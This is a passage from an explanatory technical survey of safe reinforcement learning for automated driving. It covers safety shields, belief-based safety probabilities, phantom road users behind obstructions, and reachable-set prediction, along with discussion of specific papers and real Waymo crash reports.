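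The guarantee is weaker than the threshold λ implies. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 runs without a collision exclude only collision rates above 0.03%, which is three times λ. The threshold also limits the risk of only one action at a time. P_S is calculated as if the car drives as safely as possible afterwards, but at the next step the policy may pick another action that only just qualifies. A turn of 28 steps, each with a 0.01% risk, has a total risk of 0.28%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) prevents this build-up with a "violation budget". The budget starts as the risk tolerated for the whole trip, and the shield permits a choice only if the budget expected to be needed afterwards is no larger than what remains.

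### From a known state to a belief

These experiments gave the ego vehicle a perfect view of every position and speed, and even of the other car's route. If it has only a belief b, the obvious step is to average:

P_S(b, a) = Σ b(s) · P_S(s, a)

Suppose turning now has a P_S of 1 if the lane behind the truck is empty, 0.95 if a motorcycle is hidden there, and 0.5 if one is in view. Weighting these values by the belief computed above gives 0.727 · 1 + 0.254 · 0.95 + 0.019 · 0.5, or about 0.978, so the filter blocks the turn.

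This kind of averaging, known as the QMDP approximation, is too optimistic because each P_S(s, a) assumes that the ego vehicle will know the state from the next step on. Suppose that if the ego vehicle pulls out, a motorcycle will pass either just in front of it or just behind it, with even odds. The ego vehicle must stop if the motorcycle passes in front and drive on if it passes behind. Pulling out has a P_S of 1 in both cases, so the average is also 1. But if the ego vehicle still cannot tell which case it is in when it has to act, it will choose wrongly half the time.

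QMDP therefore gives an upper bound on the probability of success, as Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. A safety filter needs a lower bound. The paper computes both bounds with the SARSOP solver, which evaluates plans whose actions depend only on what the agent will have observed. Averaging the success probability of any such fixed plan over the belief doesn't overestimate it, so the best plan found so far gives a lower bound. With the motorcycle, "stop" and "drive on" each succeed half the time, so the lower bound is 0.5, whereas QMDP gives 1.

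Bouton and colleagues tested this method on grid worlds, where an agent moves from cell to cell. In one, they simulated a policy 10,000 times and found a success rate close to the computed lower bound of about 0.90. A rover problem with 12,545 states took less than 90 seconds. A drone problem with only 2,402 states ran for three and a half hours and hit the memory limit before reaching the desired precision, because the drone had to track an agent that could be almost anywhere outside its field of view. A self-driving car faces the same sort of problem when a truck hides another car.

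### Perception errors and crowded junctions

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, accept the optimism of QMDP because it is fast to compute. As a result, their ego vehicle never edges forward just to see more. They argue that it doesn't need to, since it sees more anyway as it moves toward its goal.

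Their belief is the set of estimates from five recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The networks were trained on 3,000 simulated 40-second trajectories. Each network uses noisy sensor readings to estimate the true state of one car and one pedestrian, and the probability that each is present. While the ego vehicle waits beside an obstructed lane, the estimated probability of a car in that lane rises, because the networks have learned that new cars keep arriving.

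Five estimates represent a full distribution poorly. Each network is trained to minimise squared error, so it learns to predict the average. If a hidden car is equally likely to be 10 or 30 metres back, the prediction that minimises this error is 20 metres, and all five networks may predict it. Bouton and colleagues left a comparison with standard tracking filters to later work.

To handle busy junctions, they split the scene into small groups, each with the ego vehicle, one other car, one pedestrian and one obstacle. Four cars, three pedestrians and one obstacle make twelve groups. The filter looks up the safety probability for each group and uses the lowest:

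P_S(b, a) = min P_S(bᵢ, a)

The method also adds one unseen car and one unseen pedestrian, a simple form of the phantom road users discussed in the next section. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of groups instead of exponentially, but with one pedestrian and more than seven cars, choosing an action still took longer than the 0.1-second time step.

Taking the minimum is a second source of optimism, because avoiding everyone is at least as hard as avoiding the most dangerous group. If the ego vehicle has an independent 99% chance of avoiding each of ten cars, its chance of avoiding all ten is about 90%, but the minimum is 99%. Bouton and colleagues worry more that a car guided by the most dangerous group may be too cautious in heavy traffic. The thesis *Safe and scalable planning under uncertainty for autonomous driving* (Bouton, 2020) uses deep reinforcement learning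 to narrow the gap between the decomposed solution and the optimal one.

The driving tests used a simulated T-junction, again with 10,000 runs. With noisy sensors, hand-written rules caused fewer collisions when they used the belief updater instead of raw readings. When an obstacle hid the approaching car, the complete method had no collisions and crossed about as quickly as the others. In the two scenarios with perfect sensing, plain reinforcement learning was the fastest and had the most collisions. In a steady flow of cars and pedestrians, plain reinforcement learning took about half as long as the rules. The complete method was nearly as fast and much safer.

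### If the driver model is wrong

In both driving studies, the drivers in the tests follow essentially the same model that the filter uses. In the first study, other cars yield to pedestrians, follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and deviate from the model's acceleration by at most 1 m/s². The table of P_S assigns zero probability to harder acceleration. Bouton and colleagues warn that the results carry over to real traffic only if the model is conservative.

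Estimating the model from data does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the designer records 1,000 crossings in which no oncoming driver accelerates. The best single estimate of the probability that a driver accelerates is zero, which gives an estimated P_S of 1 for turning. But by the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. If every accelerating driver would cause a collision, P_S could be as low as 0.997, below the 0.9999 the filter requires. The designer would need about 30,000 such crossings before the turn could pass the filter.

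For each action, the shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues takes a set of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence, and uses the worst member of the set. In their experiments, shields built on single estimates of the probabilities could violate the safety requirement, while theirs met it and left the agent more freedom as the data grew. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-estimates the model while the agent trains. In most of its environments, the agent had about as many safety violations as one whose shield used the true model. Neither method helps if the recorded drivers differ from those the car will meet.

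### Shields that need no probabilities

It is easier to list what other drivers might do than to say how often they do it. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build shields from such a list alone. In place of a belief, their shield tracks the belief support B, the set of states that remain possible. After an action a and an observation o, the new support is

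B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and Z(o | s′, a) > 0 }

After the sensors read the lane behind the truck as clear, the support still contains all three states, because the sensors sometimes miss a visible motorcycle. In the support, the state with a probability of 1.9% counts as much as the one with 72.7%.

A support is "winning" if some policy is certain to avoid every unsafe state from there and reaches the goal with probability one. The shield permits an action only if every support that could follow it is also winning. As long as the model includes every transition that can really happen, an agent that obeys the shield never enters an unsafe state, during training or afterwards (δ = 0). Extra transitions only make the shield stricter. The agent is guaranteed to reach the goal only if the model has no extra transitions either and the agent keeps trying all the permitted actions,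 and even then there is no limit on how long it may take.

In traffic, this amounts to the worst-case constraint from the previous section, so the designer must again choose the bounds of the set, such as the physical limits on acceleration used later to define reachable sets.

Carr and colleagues tested their shields on six grid worlds, such as a maze with traps and a chase in which the agent must evade a faster robot. On average, a standard learning algorithm broke the safety requirement in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without a shield and in none with one. Violations during training rose to 1,867 when they switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, but only to 27 when they phased it out gradually. The shield also sped up learning in most of the grid worlds, because agents that don't crash early reach the goal more often. It helped little in the chase, where an agent choosing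 at random among permitted actions still reached the exit in only 8% of episodes.

The main obstacle is the number of supports. A set of n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, so a maze with 101 states has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible supports. The algorithm does not go through them one by one, but it still took ten minutes on that maze and had not finished a maze with 401 states after 100,000 seconds.

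*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the world into parts and computes a shield for each. Splitting forty states into four parts of ten reduces the number of supports from about a trillion to 4,092. Each part also includes the states just across its border, where the local model stops, and any unsafe states among them stay forbidden. When the agent's support spans several parts, the agent may take only actions that all the local shields permit.

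This cut the time for the 101-state maze from 598 to 55 seconds, and produced a shield for the 401-state maze in 27 minutes. Where the paper lists the sizes of both, the largest environment it solved has only about five times as many states as the largest the older method could handle, although the paper describes the gain as environments "two orders of magnitude larger". Agents with the combined shields had no safety violations, but during training they reached the goal in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield.

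Combining local shields can also leave the agent with no permitted action. This happens when one shield permits only stopping and another only driving on, as with the motorcycle that may pass on either side. The pair of tables for the car and the pedestrian had the same problem. The fallback there was hard braking, which works only where braking is always safe. Carr and colleagues chose their divisions by hand, mostly by splitting the grid into quadrants, and neither of their two papers includes a driving test.

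### Learning from a teacher that sees everything

Shields need an explicit model of traffic. Another approach leaves the estimation of hidden states to the policy itself and uses the simulator's full information only during training. Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, trains two policies on a simulated highway. The teacher sees the true positions and speeds of the four nearest cars. The student sees only its last three observations, with noise added and some cars missing. They take turns driving, and the student learns to maximise

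E[ Q(s, a) − α log π(a | h) ] − w · ‖π(h) − D(h)‖²

Here h is the student's recent observations, Q is the estimated value of an action, and the α term is a bonus for varied behaviour. D is a network that predicts the teacher's action from the same observations. The weight w determines how closely the student must follow that prediction during training, after which the student drives alone.

Haklidir compared fixed weights with an adaptive one. Five networks predict the student's next observation, and w rises toward 0.5 when they disagree and falls toward 0.01 when they agree. A further version simply lowers w from 0.5 to 0.01 in a straight line over the training run. The table gives the average return, a score that combines speed, lane-keeping and collisions, with 10%, 25% or 50% of the other cars missing from each observation:

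| Guidance | 10% missing | 25% missing | 50% missing | Worst run at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 136.6 | 81.9 | 75.2 | 61.7 |
| Fixed, w = 0.01 | 138.2 | 121.7 | 96.2 | 55.6 |
| Fixed, w = 0.1 | 114.2 | 117.0 | 105.6 | 74.7 |
| Adaptive | 138.8 | 126.6 | 89.2 | 72.5 |
| Straight-line decrease | – | – | 116.5 | 103.3 |

With few cars missing, the unguided policy did about as well as the best guided one. With 25% missing, the guided policy did much better, partly because it had a longer memory, whereas the unguided policy saw only the latest observation. An adaptive student restricted to one observation scored 108.7, so guidance accounts for roughly 27 points of the improvement and the longer memory for another 18. With half the cars missing, the straight-line schedule did best.

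These differences are uncertain because the results at 50% come from three runs per method, and most of the others from one. In a separate run with the same settings and random seed, the adaptive student scored 134.0 instead of 98.8, a larger gap than most of those between methods. The driving was also unsafe by any practical standard. The student with w = 0.01 had collision rates of 17.8%, 20.9% and 26.7% at the three levels.

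The adaptive weight failed because the networks quickly learned to agree with each other about missing cars. A missing car appears as zeros both in their input and in the observation they have to predict, so they all learn to predict zeros. At the hardest level, the weight stayed clearly above its minimum for only about 2,800 of 50,000 training steps. Haklidir calls this problem "observability blindness", because the networks' disagreement measures uncertainty about the cars in view but not about the missing ones. Haklidir proposes, but did not test, training the networks to predict the full state. The belief updater by Bouton and colleagues already does this, since its networks learn the true positions of hidden cars.

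In Haklidir's highway environment, cars also disappear from the observations at random, independently at each step, so even at the hardest level a given car is missing from all three of the student's observations only one time in eight. In real traffic, however, a parked truck can hide a motorcycle for several seconds.

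## Road users hidden behind obstructions

A motorcycle hidden behind a parked truck produces no sensor readings, and a more precise sensor would not change that. By contrast, if a noisy sensor places an oncoming car 60 metres away with an error of 3 metres, more readings reduce the error, and a tracking filter can follow the car from one reading to the next. When the view is blocked, the safety margin G depends on the distance to a road user who may not be there.

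Suppose the ego vehicle is passing a parked truck, with one metre between the truck's side and the ego vehicle's path. Someone may step out from in front of the truck. The ego vehicle sees them only once they clear the truck's side, needs half a second to react, and brakes at 6 m/s². A person walking at 1 m/s reaches the ego vehicle's path one second after coming into view. To be sure of stopping by then, the ego vehicle can drive no faster than 3 m/s (11 km/h). A child running at 3 m/s reaches the path in a third of a second, before the brakes come on, so the ego vehicle can't be sure of stopping in time at any speed.

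One approach is to assume that a phantom road user, a hypothetical person or vehicle, is at the edge of the visible area and moves as dangerously as the designer's limits allow. With a walking phantom, the car could go no faster than 11 km/h past any parked truck, and with a running one it would have to stop.

Another response is to assign a probability to the phantom road user. If someone steps out at the critical moment beside one truck in 2,000, driving past without slowing carries a collision risk of at most 0.05%. That is acceptable if the tolerance δ is 0.1% but not if it is 0.01%. The decision also depends on how often people step out, which the car's sensors cannot measure on the spot.

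The car can also change position to see more of the hidden area, or to see it sooner. With two metres of clearance instead of one, the walking phantom takes two seconds to reach the car's path, and the highest safe speed rises from 11 to 32 km/h.

### Learning to creep

Isele, Rahimi and colleagues trained deep Q-networks to turn left across two lanes in a traffic simulator (*Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Objects 30, 60 or 90 metres long blocked the view of the nearer lane. The networks estimated the total future reward of each action from a bird's-eye grid of the junction, which showed the speed and heading of each visible car and flagged every cell that was out of sight. The other cars never braked, so overlooking one was more likely to end in a collision than on a real road.

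One network could only wait or go, and once it chose to go, it had to complete the turn. Another could also creep forward before going. A third could speed up, slow down or hold its speed at any point. For comparison, a hand-written rule crept forward and went only when the time to collision with the visible cars was long enough. Each cell gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, the share that succeeded, and the average time a successful turn took. Almost all the remaining runs timed out.

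| Policy | 30 m obstruction | 60 m obstruction | 90 m obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule with creeping | 0%, 84.1%, 28.6 s | 0%, 83.1%, 28.9 s | 0%, 87.6%, 28.7 s |
| Learned: wait or go | 29.2%, 70.7%, 12.0 s | 36.7%, 57.2%, 21.3 s | 27.9%, 26.3%, 30.8 s |
| Learned: wait, creep or go | 7.1%, 92.8%, 11.7 s | 7.1%, 92.9%, 16.0 s | 3.7%, 96.3%, 16.0 s |
| Learned: free choice of acceleration | 7.3%, 92.6%, 9.6 s | 11.1%, 88.9%, 9.9 s | 13.8%, 86.2%, 10.3 s |

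The network that could creep learned from reward alone when to do so, and had far fewer collisions than the one that could only wait or go. It still collided much more often than the rule, which had no collisions. The reward helps to explain why. In the tests without obstructions, it was 1 for completing the manoeuvre, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. If the same values applied here, and ignoring discounting, colliding instead of completing the manoeuvre reduced the total reward by as much as 220 seconds of waiting. A policy that collides in 7.1% of runs would then match the reward of one that never collides if it saved about 16 seconds per run. With 30-metre obstructions, the creeping network was 17 seconds faster than the rule.

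Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, penalised risky situations instead of collisions alone. Their network receives the distances and speeds of up to five real cars and, for each crossing lane, a phantom car at the point where the view ends, driving at the speed limit. Twice a second it chooses between stopping, driving at 1 m/s and driving at 5 m/s. The reward at each step is

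R = 0.8 · R_risk + 0.2 · v/5,

where v is the ego vehicle's speed in m/s. R_risk is 0 if the ego vehicle can still stop at the stop line, or can leave the conflict zone at least 3 seconds before the other car could arrive. It is −1 if the ego vehicle can neither stop short of the zone nor leave it 0.1 seconds ahead of the other car. Between these limits the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, and the most dangerous car determines the total.

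This reward still trades safety against speed. If the ego vehicle can no longer stop, driving at 5 m/s with a gap of about 1.55 seconds has an R_risk of −0.25, which makes the total reward for that step zero, the same as for standing still in complete safety.

Kamran and colleagues compared this policy with one that had the same network but a collision-based reward. The collision-based policy tended to drive fast toward a blocked view and then stop suddenly, while the risk-aware policy drove slowly more often and stopped less. The risk-aware policy succeeded more often in most of the harder tests, which included denser traffic, worse obstructions and noisier speed measurements.

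When the sensor range was cut to 40 metres, a hand-written rule that let the car move only if the worst case was safe could find no safe action except stopping, whereas the learned policy still crossed the junction. A hidden car that could be approaching at 50 km/h would cover 40 metres in 2.9 seconds and 70 metres in 5 seconds. A car that needs four seconds to clear the junction can therefore rule out a collision if it sees 70 metres of empty lane, but not if it sees only 40. A policy that crosses with only 40 metres in view takes a risk, and the reward does not express that risk as a probability.

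### Keeping the safety probability above a threshold

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, make this probability explicit. Let S be the event that the ego vehicle keeps a minimum distance from every pedestrian, visible or not, over the next T seconds. The long-term safety probability is

Ψ = P(S | what the ego vehicle can observe),

and the aim is to keep the probability of S at or above 1 − δ.

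A standard approach in control theory, set invariance, keeps the traffic state inside a set from which the car can always remain safe. This requires knowing the state, which includes the position of any hidden pedestrian. Wang and colleagues apply the idea to Ψ instead, which the car can calculate without seeing anyone, and call this probabilistic invariance. At every step, the car's action must satisfy

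expected rate of change of Ψ ≥ −η · (Ψ − (1 − δ)),

where η is a constant between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, a car at Ψ = 0.95 may let Ψ fall by up to 0.01 per second. A car at Ψ = 0.85 has to raise it by at least 0.01 per second.

The condition works by limiting how fast the average excess of Ψ over 1 − δ can shrink. After a step of length Δt, at least a fraction 1 − ηΔt of the excess remains, or 99% with η = 0.2 and steps of 0.05 seconds. An average excess that starts at zero or above therefore never becomes negative. The proof assumes that the car starts with a safety probability of at least 1 − δ and can always find an action that meets the condition. The guarantee is also an average over everything that might happen, so Ψ can drop far below 1 − δ in a run where a pedestrian steps out close to the car.

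For a car that stays in its lane, Ψ depends only on its position p and speed v as long as no pedestrian is in view. The acceleration u is the rate of change of v, so the condition becomes

(∂Ψ/∂v) · u + (∂Ψ/∂p) · v ≥ −η · (Ψ − (1 − δ)).

Every term here except u is known or can be estimated, so the condition is a linear limit on acceleration. Suppose the car is driving at 8 m/s with Ψ = 0.88, and that Ψ falls by 0.04 for every extra m/s of speed and by 0.005 for every metre closer to the crossing. With the same δ and η as before, the condition is −0.04u − 0.04 ≥ 0.004, so u can be at most −1.1 and the car must brake at 1.1 m/s² or harder.

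Near the crossing, going faster may increase Ψ, because the car gets past before anyone steps out. The same inequality then sets a minimum acceleration. In one sample run, the car slowed down as it approached and sped up again after a critical point. The method always picks the permitted acceleration closest to the output of the car's ordinary controller.

Wang and colleagues simulate many runs from each starting position and speed, and estimate Ψ as the share of runs without a collision within 10 seconds. Pedestrians come out from behind a parked truck at random times and cross at 1 m/s. The first pedestrian's waiting time follows a bell curve centred on 1.5 seconds and cut off at 0 and 10 seconds, and the intervals between later pedestrians centre on 6 seconds. The simulated car holds its speed until it sees someone and then brakes. Wang and colleagues store the results in a table with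 steps of 2 metres and 0.5 m/s and calculate the slopes from neighbouring entries, so the car has little to compute while driving.

The table's entries have sampling errors. With 1,000 runs, an entry of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.01, and a tolerance of one in a million would require millions of runs per entry. The table's only inputs are position and speed, so Ψ does not depend on how long the crossing has been clear.

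The theorem requires the condition at every step, but the algorithm in the experiment imposes it only once Ψ has fallen to 1 − δ or below. Until then, the ordinary controller drives without restriction. The theorem therefore does not directly cover the tested controller, and the evidence for that controller comes from the tests.

In the experiment, the ordinary controller is a cruise controller that holds a constant speed, but it could be a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Because Ψ depends on how the car drives while nobody is in view, a learned policy would need its own table, and further training would make that table out of date.

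### Results in the CARLA simulator

Wang and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 50 random runs for each setting. They compared it with five other controllers. Worst-case braking applies the brakes with a fixed force whenever the estimated risk is above zero. The planned-stop controller halts at the crossing whether or not anyone is visible. OA-MPC plans a path that is safe against phantom pedestrians moving at up to 1 m/s. TransFuser is a driving network trained to imitate an expert. Plain cruise control holds a set speed and brakes when it sees a pedestrian. Each table cell gives the share of safe runs and the average travel time.

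| Controller | From 180 m at 2 m/s, δ = 10% | From 120 m at 6 m/s, δ = 5% | From 60 m at 2 m/s, δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on Ψ | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Worst-case braking | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| Planned stop | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 98%, 25.3 s |
| OA-MPC | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
| TransFuser | 53%, 33.8 s | 70%, 19.1 s | 80%, 8.3 s |
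| Plain cruise control | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s | 90%, 14.9 s |

From 180 metres, the car took less than half as long with the limit on Ψ as with worst-case braking, and had at most one more collision in 50 runs. But plain cruise control had no collisions from that distance and took only 6 seconds longer than the limit on Ψ. Cruise control averaged about 5.5 m/s there and about 13 m/s from 120 metres, where it collided in a quarter of the runs. A low enough fixed speed can therefore be safe without a model of hidden pedestrians. Calculating Ψ had a clearer advantage from 60 metres, where the method was both faster and safer than cruise control.

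OA-MPC collided in up to 18% of runs, although it plans for the worst case and so should have been among the safest. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its inaccurate model of the car's motion. Planning for the worst-case pedestrian does not help if the car fails to follow the plan.

TransFuser's results say little about learned drivers in general. Wang and colleagues used the published network without retraining it for this scene, and suggest that the difference between its training and the test caused the collisions. It also slowed down for trees and street lights. (Its 53% cannot be exact for 50 runs, since 26 safe runs would be 52% and 27 would be 54%.)

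With so few runs, the safety figures are imprecise. At 95% confidence, 49 safe runs out of 50 show only that the true safety rate is at least about 91%. That barely meets the 90% target from 180 metres and falls short of the 95% target from 120 metres. Two further settings, from 180 metres at 5 m/s and from 120 metres at 3 m/s, had no collisions. The five settings together had two collisions in 250 runs, which puts the average failure rate below about 2.5% at the same confidence level. Changing η between 0.05 and 1 made little difference, with 96% to 100% of runs safe.

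The guarantee holds only if the model of pedestrian arrivals is right. This is the assumption that matters most on a real road, and none of these figures tests it. In the main tests, the pedestrians followed the same distribution that Wang and colleagues had used to calculate Ψ. Suppose that, at a given speed, the car will hit anyone who steps out during one critical second. If the model gives a 5% probability that someone will step out in that second, then Ψ is 0.95 and the car drives on at δ = 10%. Outside a school at the end of the day, the true probability might be 30%. The car would then be safe only 70% of the time, although the table would still give Ψ as 0.95.

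### Moving to see more

Creeping forward works well if the obstruction is stationary. Behind a slow truck on a two-lane road, the blind area moves with the ego vehicle, and the driver has to pull out a little to see whether the oncoming lane is clear. Choosing movements partly for what they reveal is called active perception, which the QMDP approximation from the previous section cannot produce.

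*Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception* (Jia, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy, Pad-AI, to make such movements. The policy receives the outline of the visible area, the lane lines and the recent paths of the cars in view. Every second it picks a new smooth three-second manoeuvre, choosing the final speed and sideways position. These longer actions make probing easier to discover by trial and error than small changes in steering and acceleration do. The policy learned poorly when it made a new choice every 0.1 seconds, and reacted too slowly to emergencies when it made one every two seconds.

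During training, cars emerge from hidden areas at random times and speeds, at first mostly near the edges of those areas. A second network predicts the paths of other vehicles, and a safety check aborts a manoeuvre if it would bring the ego vehicle too close to one of them. The reward is positive for a completed manoeuvre, zero for an aborted one and negative for a collision.

Jia and colleagues compared Pad-AI with three other planners over 100 runs per scene in CARLA. Each cell gives the success rate, the collision rate and the average speed in successful runs.

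| Planner | Behind a slow truck | Blocked T-junction | Blocked crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible traffic only | 63%, 37%, 12.3 m/s | 54%, 46%, 12.1 m/s | 23%, 77%, 11.7 m/s |
| Worst-case phantoms | 100%, 0%, 5.9 m/s | 23%, 0%, 5.9 m/s | 12%, 0%, 5.1 m/s |
| Game theory | 100%, 0%, 9.4 m/s | 100%, 0%, 8.8 m/s | 67%, 33%, 10.5 m/s |
| Pad-AI | 100%, 0%, 9.5 m/s | 100%, 0%, 9.3 m/s | 100%, 0%, 7.1 m/s |

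The planner with worst-case phantoms never collided, but it stayed behind the truck and usually failed to cross the junctions. The game-theory planner treats a hidden driver as an opponent and also moves to get a better view. It did about as well as Pad-AI until hidden cars could come from both sides. It took 328 seconds on average to compute an overtaking path, while Pad-AI took less than 0.05 seconds.

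In the simulator, Pad-AI appears to drive like a careful human. Behind the truck, it slows down, edges out, and either overtakes quickly or drops back if it sees an oncoming car. Removing the visible area from its inputs reduced its overtaking success rate by 42%, which suggests that the policy uses information about what it cannot see.

Jia and colleagues describe the safety check as a guarantee, but it relies on a network that predicts paths from the same observations the policy receives, so there is no predicted path for a car that has not yet come into view. How far Pad-AI edges out before such a car appears depends on the hidden traffic in its training, where the other drivers followed predefined behaviours meant to cover everything plausible. With only 100 runs per scene, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3%. Jia and colleagues left tests on real roads to later work.

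### Crashes on real roads

Driverless cars have hit people who came out from behind other vehicles. On 6 February 2024, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, collided with a cyclist at a four-way stop in San Francisco. Waymo described the crash in *Report 30270-7075* (2024), a mandatory report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle regulator. According to Waymo, the car had stopped and was driving straight on when an oncoming delivery truck passed it. The cyclist, who was behind the truck and had not stopped or yielded, turned sharply left across the car's path. The car braked heavily but could not stop in time. The report lists minor injuries and a speed of 11 mph (18 km/h), but does not specify whether this was the speed at impact. California's Department of Motor Vehicles reviewed the crash, according to Reuters' *Waymo robotaxi accident with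 San Francisco cyclist draws regulatory review* (2024).

The truck was moving, so the area it hid moved too. A planner that placed phantoms only behind parked vehicles, or assumed that phantoms obey stop signs, would not have allowed for this cyclist.

On 23 January 2026, another Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board released a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), on 3 March. At about 8:30 in the morning, five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo car, which was empty, was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but struck her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need to go to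 hospital.

The speed limit there was 25 mph, and a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause and gave no speed at impact. Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Report 30270-13850* (2026), lists 6 mph.

The official accounts differ on what hid the girl. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes her running out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the later NTSB account, based on video, describes a queue of vehicles. The difference affects where a planner should expect hidden pedestrians, because someone could step out of any gap in a queue. A pedestrian model in which everyone walks at 1 m/s would also not cover a child crossing at a rapid pace.

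Waymo states in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison covers only the response after she came into view, not how fast a careful driver would have been going beside a queue of cars at a school before anyone was visible. Phantoms and limits on Ψ are meant to improve that earlier choice of speed. NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to examine, among other things, whether the car had exercised appropriate caution given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of other children.

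## Forecasting other cars from physical limits, past behaviour and driver types

The oncoming car at the crossing is in plain view, 60 metres away and moving at 12 m/s, but the ego vehicle must still predict how far that car will travel in the next four seconds. The earlier calculation assumed a probability for each action the driver might take. On the road, a forecast can be based on the other car's physical limits, the errors of past forecasts, or what this driver has done in the last few seconds.

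### Every position the other car could reach

A reachable set contains every state the other car could be in at a later time, given limits on its motion. Suppose the oncoming car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 4 m/s². After one second it will have moved between 8 and 14 metres. After four seconds it may have stopped at 9 metres or travelled as far as 80. The crossing point lies inside this range, so the lower bound on the gap is −20 metres, and the ego vehicle must wait.

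To cover 80 metres, the other driver would have to reach 100 km/h in the middle of a junction. Designers therefore add traffic rules to the physical limits. If the oncoming car keeps to a speed limit of 50 km/h, it covers at most 55 metres, and the lower bound on the gap rises to 4.9 metres, just short of the 5 required. If the oncoming car were 2 metres further away, the ego vehicle could turn.

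This bound needs no probabilities and holds with certainty (δ = 0), but only for drivers who stay within the limits. A driver who exceeds them and accelerates to 60 km/h covers 64 metres in the same four seconds. Starting from 62 metres away, that driver reaches the crossing point while the ego vehicle is still on it.

The ego vehicle can compute reachable sets as it drives. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this is the practical way to verify a learned policy, because a check made on the road has to cover only the present situation. Checking the policy in advance would mean listing every traffic situation that could occur and repeating the check after every policy update.

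### A shield for changing lanes

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, built such a shield at the Technical University of Munich. Their policy chooses between changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right and carrying on in the same lane. Before each choice, the shield goes through these steps:

1. A program called SPOT computes the area that each surrounding vehicle could occupy in each time interval ahead. It uses physical limits and traffic rules, such as the ban on driving backwards on a motorway.
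2. A motion planner generates paths of up to 2.7 seconds for each action and drops those that the ego vehicle cannot physically follow.
3. The shield adds full braking to the end of each path. The car never carries out this braking, which serves only to check that it could still get to safety.
4. An action counts as safe if the ego vehicle's area never overlaps with an area another vehicle could occupy, and if the car ends in a state from which it can stay safe indefinitely.
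5. The policy chooses among the safe actions. If there are none, a verified cruise controller takes over and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.

Krasowski and colleagues trained and tested policies on highD, a set of recordings of traffic on German motorways. For each task they removed one recorded car, started the ego vehicle where that car had started, and set the goal to where that car had ended up about 12 seconds later. They tried a network with a memory of earlier steps and one without.

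| Policy | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, with memory | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| No shield, without memory | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Shield, with memory | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Shield, without memory | 0.0% | 75.4% |

The recorded cars cannot react to the ego vehicle, so Krasowski and colleagues excluded collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause, such as a recorded car hitting it from behind. The zeros therefore mean that the shielded policies caused no collisions.

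The shielded policies drove at almost the same average speed as the people in the recordings, but in dense traffic the predicted areas left them little room to move. Most of the recorded traffic was probably too light for this to matter. The original drivers changed lanes in only about one scenario in ten.

The policies also came to depend on the shield. When Krasowski and colleagues switched it off after training, the policy with memory collided in 23% of test scenarios and the one without in 27%, because neither had been trained in dangerous situations. Policies trained without the shield and tested with it had no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of scenarios. Carr and colleagues had seen the same dependence on the shield in their grid worlds.

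For training in a simulator, adding the shield after training may therefore be enough, which saves a lot of computation. A training step took 5.46 seconds with the shield and 0.112 seconds without it. The shielded policies needed only one million steps instead of three million, but their training still took about 16 times as long.

Krasowski and colleagues warn that the guarantee depends on the physical limits in the model. The car has no safe path if the limits are too wide, and real cars can leave their predicted areas if they are too narrow. The researchers suggest testing the limits against recorded behaviour. This can reveal limits that are too narrow, but it cannot rule out a driver more extreme than any in the recordings.

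### Safe distances and blame

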